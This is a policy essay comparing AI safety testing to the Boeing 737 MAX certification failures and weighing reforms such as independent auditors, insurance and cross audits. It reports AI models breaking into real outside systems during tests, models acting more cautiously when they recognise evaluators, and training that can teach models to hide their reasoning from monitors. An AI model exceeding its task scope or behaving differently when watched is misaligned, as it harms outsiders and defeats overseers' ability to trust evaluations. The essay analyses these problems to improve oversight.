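These cases show that AI developers, like Boeing, make judgements that could cost them money. Neither these cases nor the documents on Boeing's "major" rating prove that money changed any of these judgements.

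### An untested assumption about people

Boeing relied on pilots to handle an MCAS failure but never tested how they would respond when the failure also set off other alarms. AI developers also rely on people, often their own staff, to notice when a model does something dangerous and stop it in time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. One of these safeguards is asynchronous monitoring, in which software reviews a model's actions after they happen. Anthropic tests this software, but an alert helps only if someone reads it, understands it and acts before the damage is done, and testing the software alone does not measure whether that happens.

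METR staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

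Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the risk report, so they could not check the monitoring themselves.

The first version of MCAS was also fairly safe mainly because it could do so little, regardless of what Boeing assumed about pilots. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the safety of each more capable model will depend more on the monitoring and on the people who respond to it.

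AI companies have missed warning signs. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous uses. The gap was relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and it led the company to retroactively raise its estimate of that risk, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the breach took OpenAI officials by surprise.

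Neither case measures how quickly staff respond to a clear alert, which would be the closest equivalent to putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with all the alarms on. So it is plausible that AI developers overestimate how well their staff would respond, but these cases do not establish it.

### A product that changes after its assessment

In 2016 Boeing enlarged MCAS and kept the old rating. Google may have done something similar on a much smaller scale. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

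The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that Google had cited tests of the older one.

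The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. The benchmark comparison may also exaggerate how much the model itself had changed, because Deep Think does more reasoning than the ordinary model. If Google did run the additional tests, its main failure was not publishing the results. Boeing's failure was worse, because key FAA engineers did not know that MCAS had changed.

Outside reviews can fall behind the product too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR published it 113 days later, on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. METR partly made up for the delay by publishing a separate assessment the same day of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

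An AI developer can also change the standard it tests its models against, whereas Boeing could not redefine "major" while it was redesigning MCAS. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. The new thresholds may well be better, since researchers are still learning what to measure, but changing them makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has become more dangerous.

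### Reviewers who each see one part

Knowledge of MCAS was spread across the FAA's offices. AI evaluators also often work on only a small part of the problem, though usually because of an explicit agreement.

Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess whether it was misaligned. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these limits, so the arrangement is a problem mainly if readers mistake a narrow test for a general approval.

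Greater access solves some of this. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

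The FAA, by contrast, received only a summary of the reasoning behind Boeing's hazard ratings. METR saw Anthropic's reasoning, but other experts cannot check METR's interpretation of it. This matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic does have a serious reason for withholding the evidence, because publishing a faster way to develop AI could make the risk worse.

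Documents may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and he compared giving an auditor a million documents to giving them nothing. His point applies to the MAX. The FAA had descriptions of MCAS scattered across several documents, and Boeing's engineers could have explained the danger in a conversation.

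Some AI reviewers do get a wider view. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator who works across companies can recognise a weakness that each developer might treat as a one-off. The parallel with Boeing therefore holds for many short outside tests, but less so for the newer reviews that give evaluators extensive access.

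### Concerns that stop inside the company

The members of Boeing's unit who knew about the "catastrophic" simulator result apparently never told the FAA. The known cases at AI companies are mixed, and several weaken the comparison with Boeing.

In its August report, Anthropic described a series of its own failures. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these included agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also let grading affect the reasoning that models write before they answer, which can teach a model to hide its real reasons. Boeing did not volunteer comparable facts about MCAS before the first crash.

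Anthropic also found and disclosed a security incident partly because an outsider was going to look at its records. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the omission and says the company notified everyone affected.

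Other evidence points the other way. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor is important for one of its thresholds. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this difference and reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

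A gap of 0.03 means little when the estimate is so uncertain. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report omitted the doubt, but Anthropic gave METR the private version. METR could also publish its disagreement, a channel that Boeing's unit members did not have.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about the security incidents at first. In a letter to Congress, it said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A mistake in setting up the tests did connect the models to the internet. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later backed away from the letter and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. The letter somewhat resembles Boeing's choice to describe MCAS as part of an existing system,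 but minutes recorded Boeing's motive, and no similar record of Anthropic's motive has emerged.

Outside evaluators may have their own reasons to stay quiet. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing evaluators among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators would come to share the company's outlook. Neither comment includes an example of a suppressed warning.

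Comparable evidence about AI companies would be hard for outsiders to find. Boeing's internal messages and its survey of unit members became public only after two crashes, a congressional investigation and a whistleblower. The lack of such evidence about AI companies therefore does little to show that their staff pass on every serious concern, but it also gives no reason to assume that they behave like Boeing's staff.

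### A release date that limits the testing

AI developers compete over much shorter periods than Boeing and Airbus did. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits.

The article does not name the testers or establish how common such short periods are. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 documents one case, in which METR had ten business days with the model. METR called the evaluation preliminary, but did not say that the release date had set the limit. Ten days might be enough for five tasks if they run smoothly, but they leave little time to investigate a surprising result.

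Testing is also becoming slower and more expensive for reasons unrelated to deadlines. Models now score so highly on many older tests that the results no longer separate a dangerous model from a less dangerous one. A testing company called EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using serious flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw of this kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 of them (an assumed number) would cost

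20 × $50,000 = $1 million, or

20 × $100,000 = $2 million

before anyone had run a model on it. A large developer could pay this easily, but a nonprofit evaluator might not.

There is good evidence that a developer can put safety before its schedule. According to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it delayed a release for a safety review. OpenAI acted a month after the Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody, whereas Boeing kept delivering MAX aircraft for more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

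OpenAI's response weakens the claim that release dates always take priority. But it came after a public failure, and it shows little about how much time OpenAI allows for routine testing. There is fairly good evidence that outside evaluators face time pressure, but little evidence that developers' own staff do, and staff can start testing earlier and use more computing power.

### No flight hours and few accidents

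Differences between aircraft and AI models also limit the Boeing comparison. Aviation limits the rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI has no agreed limit of this kind and no agreed unit to use in place of flight hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic expanded its search of its own records to about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

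| Incidents counted | Divided by | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9, in the AISI test | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| 4, in Anthropic's records | 9.2 million transcripts that software flagged for closer review | About 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4, in Anthropic's records | 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million |

None of these figures is a failure rate in the aviation sense. AISI had given the model a hacking task and deliberately connected it to the internet, whereas most of Anthropic's transcripts covered situations where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The two organisations also counted different kinds of behaviour. A developer that chose which situations to include when calculating its own rate could make almost any model look safe.

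Testing alone cannot easily establish a low rate either. If all 43 of AISI's runs had gone well, a tester could have ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above

1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7 percent

Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test runs without a failure. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, such as two independent sensors, but an AI model has no separate parts with long service records.

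The lack of a standard makes self-testing more worrying, because outsiders have no fixed requirement to hold a developer to. The shortage of accident records is a better argument for relying on developers. An FAA engineer could draw on decades of incidents involving many manufacturers' aircraft, but much of what people know about how new models fail comes from the companies that train and use them. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, METR's president, stressed the need for reliable information about what AI systems have actually done.

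### Deliberate misuse and models that recognise a test

Angle-of-attack sensors fail by accident. Some of the worst AI risks involve people who want a safeguard to fail and can keep trying until it does. Suppose that a model refuses to help with a weapon in all but one in 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts then has a chance of success of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

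Attackers also learn from their failures, so the true chance could be higher. A developer cannot multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to estimate the chance that both fail, as an aircraft designer might with two independent sensors, because an attacker will look for a method that defeats both.

Developers have an advantage over outsiders in judging deliberate misuse, because they can see how people try to abuse their models and can change the safeguards within days. Amodei has said that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. An outside evaluator with a few days of access would know much less about such attempts. However, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening shows that staff can miss a problem even when they have access to the records.

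Another difficulty is that models can behave differently during tests. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. When the person appeared to work at an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, Krywko reported, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer visibly do so, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

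If an AI model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested, a developer's own employees might see better behaviour than the public would. Outside testers have the same problem if the model can recognise an evaluation from the task itself. METR (2026) raised this as a weakness in Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. Boeing did not have this problem, because MCAS did not work better during testing.

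Developers may be best placed to deal with this, because they can examine a model's training and internal workings and compare how it behaves in tests and in ordinary use. But only they can do all of that, so outsiders who doubt their conclusion have few ways to check it.

### Harm before release

An AI model with internet access can harm people outside the company during a test. A badly designed Boeing simulator session could produce a misleading result, but it could not crash an airliner. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own safety testing. In the four incidents Anthropic reported, an evaluation partner had built the tests, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

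Independent testing would not have removed this danger. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but its test still affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Whoever runs a test has to contain the model, and Axios quoted Chan as saying that this becomes hard when the model is much smarter than the people who built the container.

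Developers also use new models internally, sometimes before the public can. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. A review required only before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

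That makes a developer's mistakes about its own models more worrying, because they can harm outsiders before any outsider has had a chance to examine the model. It also makes the developer's expertise harder to replace, because someone has to decide how dangerous a model might be before the first risky test, when the people training it know far more about it than anyone else.

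## Which aviation reforms could be applied to AI testing

The reforms after the 737 MAX crashes strengthened a system in which the FAA could already refuse to certify an aircraft. US law gives no agency a comparable role for AI models, so a reform that was fairly easy to make in aviation may need a new institution before it can work in AI.

| Aviation reform | What it needs in order to work | What exists for AI in the United States | Main cost |
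|---|---|---|---|
| The FAA approves each new unit member | Agreed qualifications and a body to apply them | Evaluators' own independence rules | Fewer eligible testers in a small field |
| Unit members may contact the FAA directly | An authority that can act on a warning | Some legal protection for employees who report dangers | Small |
| Fines for hiding safety-critical information | A clear duty to disclose and a good chance of detection | Modest fines under state law | Developers may avoid tests that could go badly |
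| The FAA keeps some critical judgements | A written standard and government experts | Very little | Expert salaries and some delay |
| A new assessment after a significant change | A definition of "significant" that the company does not control | Mostly developers' own definitions | Frequent retesting |
| An outside panel reviews the company's unit | Access to records and employees | Good access at a few developers; an Illinois law requiring yearly audits | Staff time and some risk of leaks |

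### Who approves the testers

Approving AI testers the way the FAA approves unit members would require agreed qualifications and a body to apply them. Technical skill is probably the easier qualification to judge. People disagree much more about which connections should disqualify a tester.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk. Others worry more about ties to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He found that its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose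 ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured". Gaps in a rule are not enough to show that, but they matter because people often move between evaluators and developers.

Congress barred FAA supervisors from overseeing a company that had employed them in the past year. Brundage and colleagues want similar cooling-off periods for AI auditors who move to or from a developer. Such a rule would be easy to write, but it would exclude some of the few people who know how a frontier developer works.

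### Should developers hire their own auditors?

Under several current proposals, AI developers would choose and pay the organisations that check them. The July 2026 version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, is a detailed example, though Trahan has since revised the bill. Under that version, each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The very largest would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

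These auditors would be more independent than Boeing's unit members in some ways. The yearly auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says the verification organisation would report every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. At Boeing, by contrast, managers controlled much of what reached the FAA.

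However, the bill's rule on fees doesn't remove the verifier's interest in winning the next contract. Few developers would be large enough to need a licensed verifier. A hypothetical verifier with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left.

Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that letting developers hire their own verifiers would push verifiers towards leniency. Competition between verifiers would make the problem worse, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because a developer could look for the least demanding one. The effect would be stronger still if a pass also protected the developer from lawsuits, as a failed California bill proposed.

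Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that verifiers, not developers, would design and run the tests. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of legislation. King also expects verifiers to protect their reputations, since no developer wants to hire one known for slow or incompetent work. But a developer that wants quick and competent work may not want strict work, so verifiers might build their reputations on speed and competence rather than strictness.

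The threat of losing a licence is a better answer, but officials would have to be able to recognise lenient work by verifiers. Weil points out that this takes much of the expertise that officials lack, which was the reason for using private verifiers. The objection is serious but not decisive, since an agency would need fewer experts to check a sample of verifiers' work than to test every model. The objection is also not the institute's settled view, as King quotes another of its researchers, Charlie Bullock, calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

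The best evidence in this dispute comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes a study by the economist Esther Duflo and her co-authors, which found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when the factories they inspected chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

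The study supports Weil's worry, but it also suggests that private auditing can work if companies do not control who checks them. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much random assignment alone achieved. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a second inspector can remeasure a factory's emissions, while two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is.

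Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool of this kind for AI. Each company would pay in perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, the contribution would be

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, or

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

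This is similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits, so cost is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that a fund might assign an assessor without the right expertise. The fund could reduce this risk by choosing at random from a short list of qualified organisations.

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance as a solution. The insurer would pay for harm that a developer caused, so it would lose money if it judged the risk too leniently. It could hire the same specialists as a verification organisation, charge more where the evidence was weak, and require fixes as a condition of cover.

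This gives the checker a good incentive, but mainly for harms that an insurer could afford to pay for. Weil accepts that a catastrophe could cost as much as the Covid-19 pandemic, which he puts at $16 trillion for the United States, and that an insurer facing such a loss would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants public oversight of those risks as well. Insurers are also excluding AI risks from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a market could work with so little historical data. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before any insured launch had failed. Insurance is therefore a plausible addition to testing, but it would not settle who should test for the worst dangers.

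### A channel to an authority, and fines for silence

Direct contact with the FAA is useful to a unit member because the agency can withhold approval of an aircraft. California's frontier AI law bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, but the state cannot withhold approval of a model. Outside evaluators depend on developers for future access, and Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard cannot prevent that dependence from influencing their work.

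The July bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to a new official in the Commerce Department. The official would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. Because the channel would cover only incidents, it would also miss many early warnings, such as the doubts Boeing's engineers raised about the design of MCAS in 2016, before any incident had occurred. Regular reports sent to the developer and the government at the same time would be a better way to raise such doubts, because nobody would need the courage to bypass their employer or client.

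A fine for withholding results needs a clear rule about what developers must disclose. Under the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer must report each assessment of catastrophic risk it carries out under its safety framework, along with the results, and may not knowingly give a false impression of them. The developer might not have to report a single alarming result, such as Boeing's "catastrophic" simulator session in 2012, if it was not part of a formal assessment. Because the developer writes the framework, it has some control over what it must report.

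California limits financial penalties under its frontier AI law to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The July bill has the same figure but treats each day as a new violation. A developer in its top tier must have spent at least $10 billion on development in three years, which comes to

$10 billion ÷ (3 × 365) ≈ $9 million a day

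The fine would therefore be at most a ninth of the developer's daily spending. Over a year it could reach $365 million, but hiding a bad result for the two weeks around a release would cost only $14 million.

Fines for withholding test results can also discourage testing, because a company that never runs a test has no result to withhold. Aviation partly avoids this by requiring the manufacturer to show compliance before it can sell the aircraft. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that a company does more testing when a regulator with a higher standard than its own can block the product. To have a similar effect, a disclosure rule for AI would need to include a list of required tests.

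### Judgements that developers should not make alone

Congress now bars the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical systems until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The closest equivalent for AI would limit when a regulator could delegate decisions about where a capability threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it, and whether people will respond to warnings in time. Developers could still run most of the tests.

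Supporters of this change sometimes overstate how independent aircraft certification is. An essay in Fortune (2026) argued that if Boeing found a structural problem, it would not be the only one deciding whether the aircraft was ready to fly. This overlooks the certification work delegated to Boeing, but the essay is right that AI developers decide for themselves what counts as passing. The European think tank interface, which also cites Boeing, says that testers of general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, which leaves room for bias.

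Taking these decisions away from developers would require a written standard. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, suggests copying the way international accounting sets its standards. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it became more independent, and in 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions.

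An AI board of this kind could stop a company from granting itself an exception, as xAI did with its limit on dishonest answers. Making the board independent could take a long time, however. Accountants took 28 years to separate theirs from the profession, and did so only because a regulator had something to withhold. Hadfield and Freedman would give more of the decision to government, because how much risk to accept depends on values as well as technique. Their point applies most clearly to setting thresholds. Deciding whether a particular model has crossed one is more technical, and a specialist body could do it under a public standard.

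### Retesting after changes and reviewing the testing team

A duty to reassess a model after a significant change depends on who decides which changes are significant. Boeing did not identify the 2016 extension of MCAS as a significant change. The July bill has the same weakness, because developers would describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model includes a "substantial modification".

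Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit should state the assumptions behind its findings, and that those findings should expire automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Under Weil's plan, an insurer would similarly review the policy after a large new training run or a decision to release a model's weights. An auditor could also write specific limits into its report, such as a maximum score on a test of autonomy or a list of tools the model may use. These limits would make it harder for the developer to argue that nothing important had changed.

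Retesting everything would be expensive. If a developer made a significant update every month and each required ten business days of testing, as long as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, testing would take

12 × 10 = 120 business days a year

or nearly half the working year for one evaluator. A sensible rule would therefore repeat only the tests that a change could affect, and require a full assessment after a large jump in ability.

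Periodic review of the developer's testing team is probably the easiest reform to copy. Reviewers mainly need documents, interviews and permission to publish, and some AI developers already give outsiders all three to some extent. The July bill would also require the yearly auditor to assess a developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. A cheaper first step could be an anonymous yearly survey of the developer's testers, like the one the FAA requires for unit members, with the answers given to an outside evaluator.

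The danger is that reviewers will check only whether a company followed its own procedures. King compares a compliance audit to a professor skimming an essay to check that it is complete. Boeing would have passed much of such an audit. New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools requires audits, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

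### Testing the same model twice

When Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, each side checked different aircraft. AI evaluators could run a better comparison by repeating some of a developer's assessments on the same model and counting the serious findings that the developer missed.

Suppose that a developer's own tests miss a serious finding in 10 percent of assessments. The chance that the outside team discovers no miss at all is

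0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent after 10 duplicated assessments

0.9^30 ≈ 4 percent after 30

Ten clean comparisons would therefore be weak evidence, because a developer with this fault would produce them about a third of the time. Thirty clean comparisons would be much stronger evidence.

The calculation assumes that the outside test catches every miss. If it caught only half, the chance of seeing no miss in 30 assessments would rise to

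0.95^30 ≈ 21 percent

The calculation also assumes that the assessments are independent. Successive models from one developer share training methods and often the same testers, so a blind spot in one assessment will probably recur in the next. The outside team would therefore learn less from thirty such assessments than the calculation suggests. Both teams could also make the same mistake, as Boeing and the FAA did about pilots, so the outside team should add tests of its own.

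Blinding matters because people who know which results count, as Boeing's staff did, may be unusually careful with them. An AI developer should submit its result before anyone randomly chooses which assessments to repeat. The outside team should record its own finding before seeing the developer's, or it may look mainly for what the developer found. Both teams should make their tests hard for the model to recognise.

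Reaching 30 would take time. If evaluators repeated one assessment every six months at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, they would need

30 ÷ (6 × 2) = 2.5 years

Even then, the result would be an average across six testing teams. At that rate, thirty comparisons at a single company would take 15 years, so evaluators would need to repeat assessments more often at any company they wanted to judge separately.

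When only one of the two teams reports a danger, someone also has to decide whether it is real or a false alarm. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recommends cross audits partly because they can expose evaluators that are too strict as well as those that are too lenient.

### What the reforms need from a public authority

Most of these reforms assume a public authority with expert staff, written standards and the power to reject a product. The US government has shown it can stop an AI model, at least for a time. According to Wilf-Townsend, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, three days after the company launched them. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models. The government had not published a standard, and Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern.

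That case suggests that standards and staff may be harder to supply than the power itself. Political independence is even harder to secure. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss a federal trade commissioner over policy despite a law limiting such removals. Wilf-Townsend concludes that Congress can no longer create an AI agency protected from the White House, and sees private auditors as a partial buffer against political pressure. This is a better argument for private auditors than the claim that competition will make them strict. An auditor chosen by the developer is not fully independent, and neither is an official whom the president can dismiss, but the same pressure is less likely to sway both.

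Voluntary arrangements are still useful because they let evaluators see confidential evidence, publish disagreements and develop better tests before any law requires this. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act largely copied procedures companies had already built, so good voluntary practices may also become a model for legislation.

But a developer can decline to take part in voluntary outside testing or end the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading developers, lets developers decide when outsiders test and how deeply. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A published warning can still have some influence, so *Why AI Evaluation Regimes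 Are Bad* goes too far in arguing that evaluations depend entirely on regulation that requires action after a bad result. But Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary schemes can weaken support for binding rules by giving an appearance of accountability.

### The case against heavy outside approval

Approval before release works best when regulators know what they are looking for. Carpenter and Ezell use the example of drug approval. A drug is an identifiable molecule, doctors know many of the ways it can cause harm, and trials can measure how often it damages the liver. A frontier model is harder to define as a product, and its possible harms are harder to list. A regulator could spend months on familiar tests, miss a new danger, and still issue a certificate that made people more confident in the model.

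Delay can also harm safety. After the June order, a large group of cybersecurity experts said the government had undermined work to protect computer systems. The order did not come from a testing regime, so it is little guide to how long a well-run one would take, but it shows that withholding a model can leave defenders worse off. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, lists the burden on American developers among its five main challenges.

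Frazier fears that an organisation designed to move quickly would gradually come to resemble an ordinary federal agency. A decision to block a model could cost a company billions of dollars, so courts would demand hearings and appeals. He would leave routine testing to competing private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk, while the government kept the power to block a model. This division seems sensible, provided developers cannot choose the most lenient body.

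These objections are strongest against a rule requiring approval for every update to every model. They are weaker against a short list of reserved decisions about the most capable models, which would need fewer experts and cause fewer delays. Frazier also suggests fixed deadlines for the agency, with temporary safeguards while a developer appeals. Congress would still have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model anyway. If the developer had to wait instead, a staff shortage at the agency would delay useful models.
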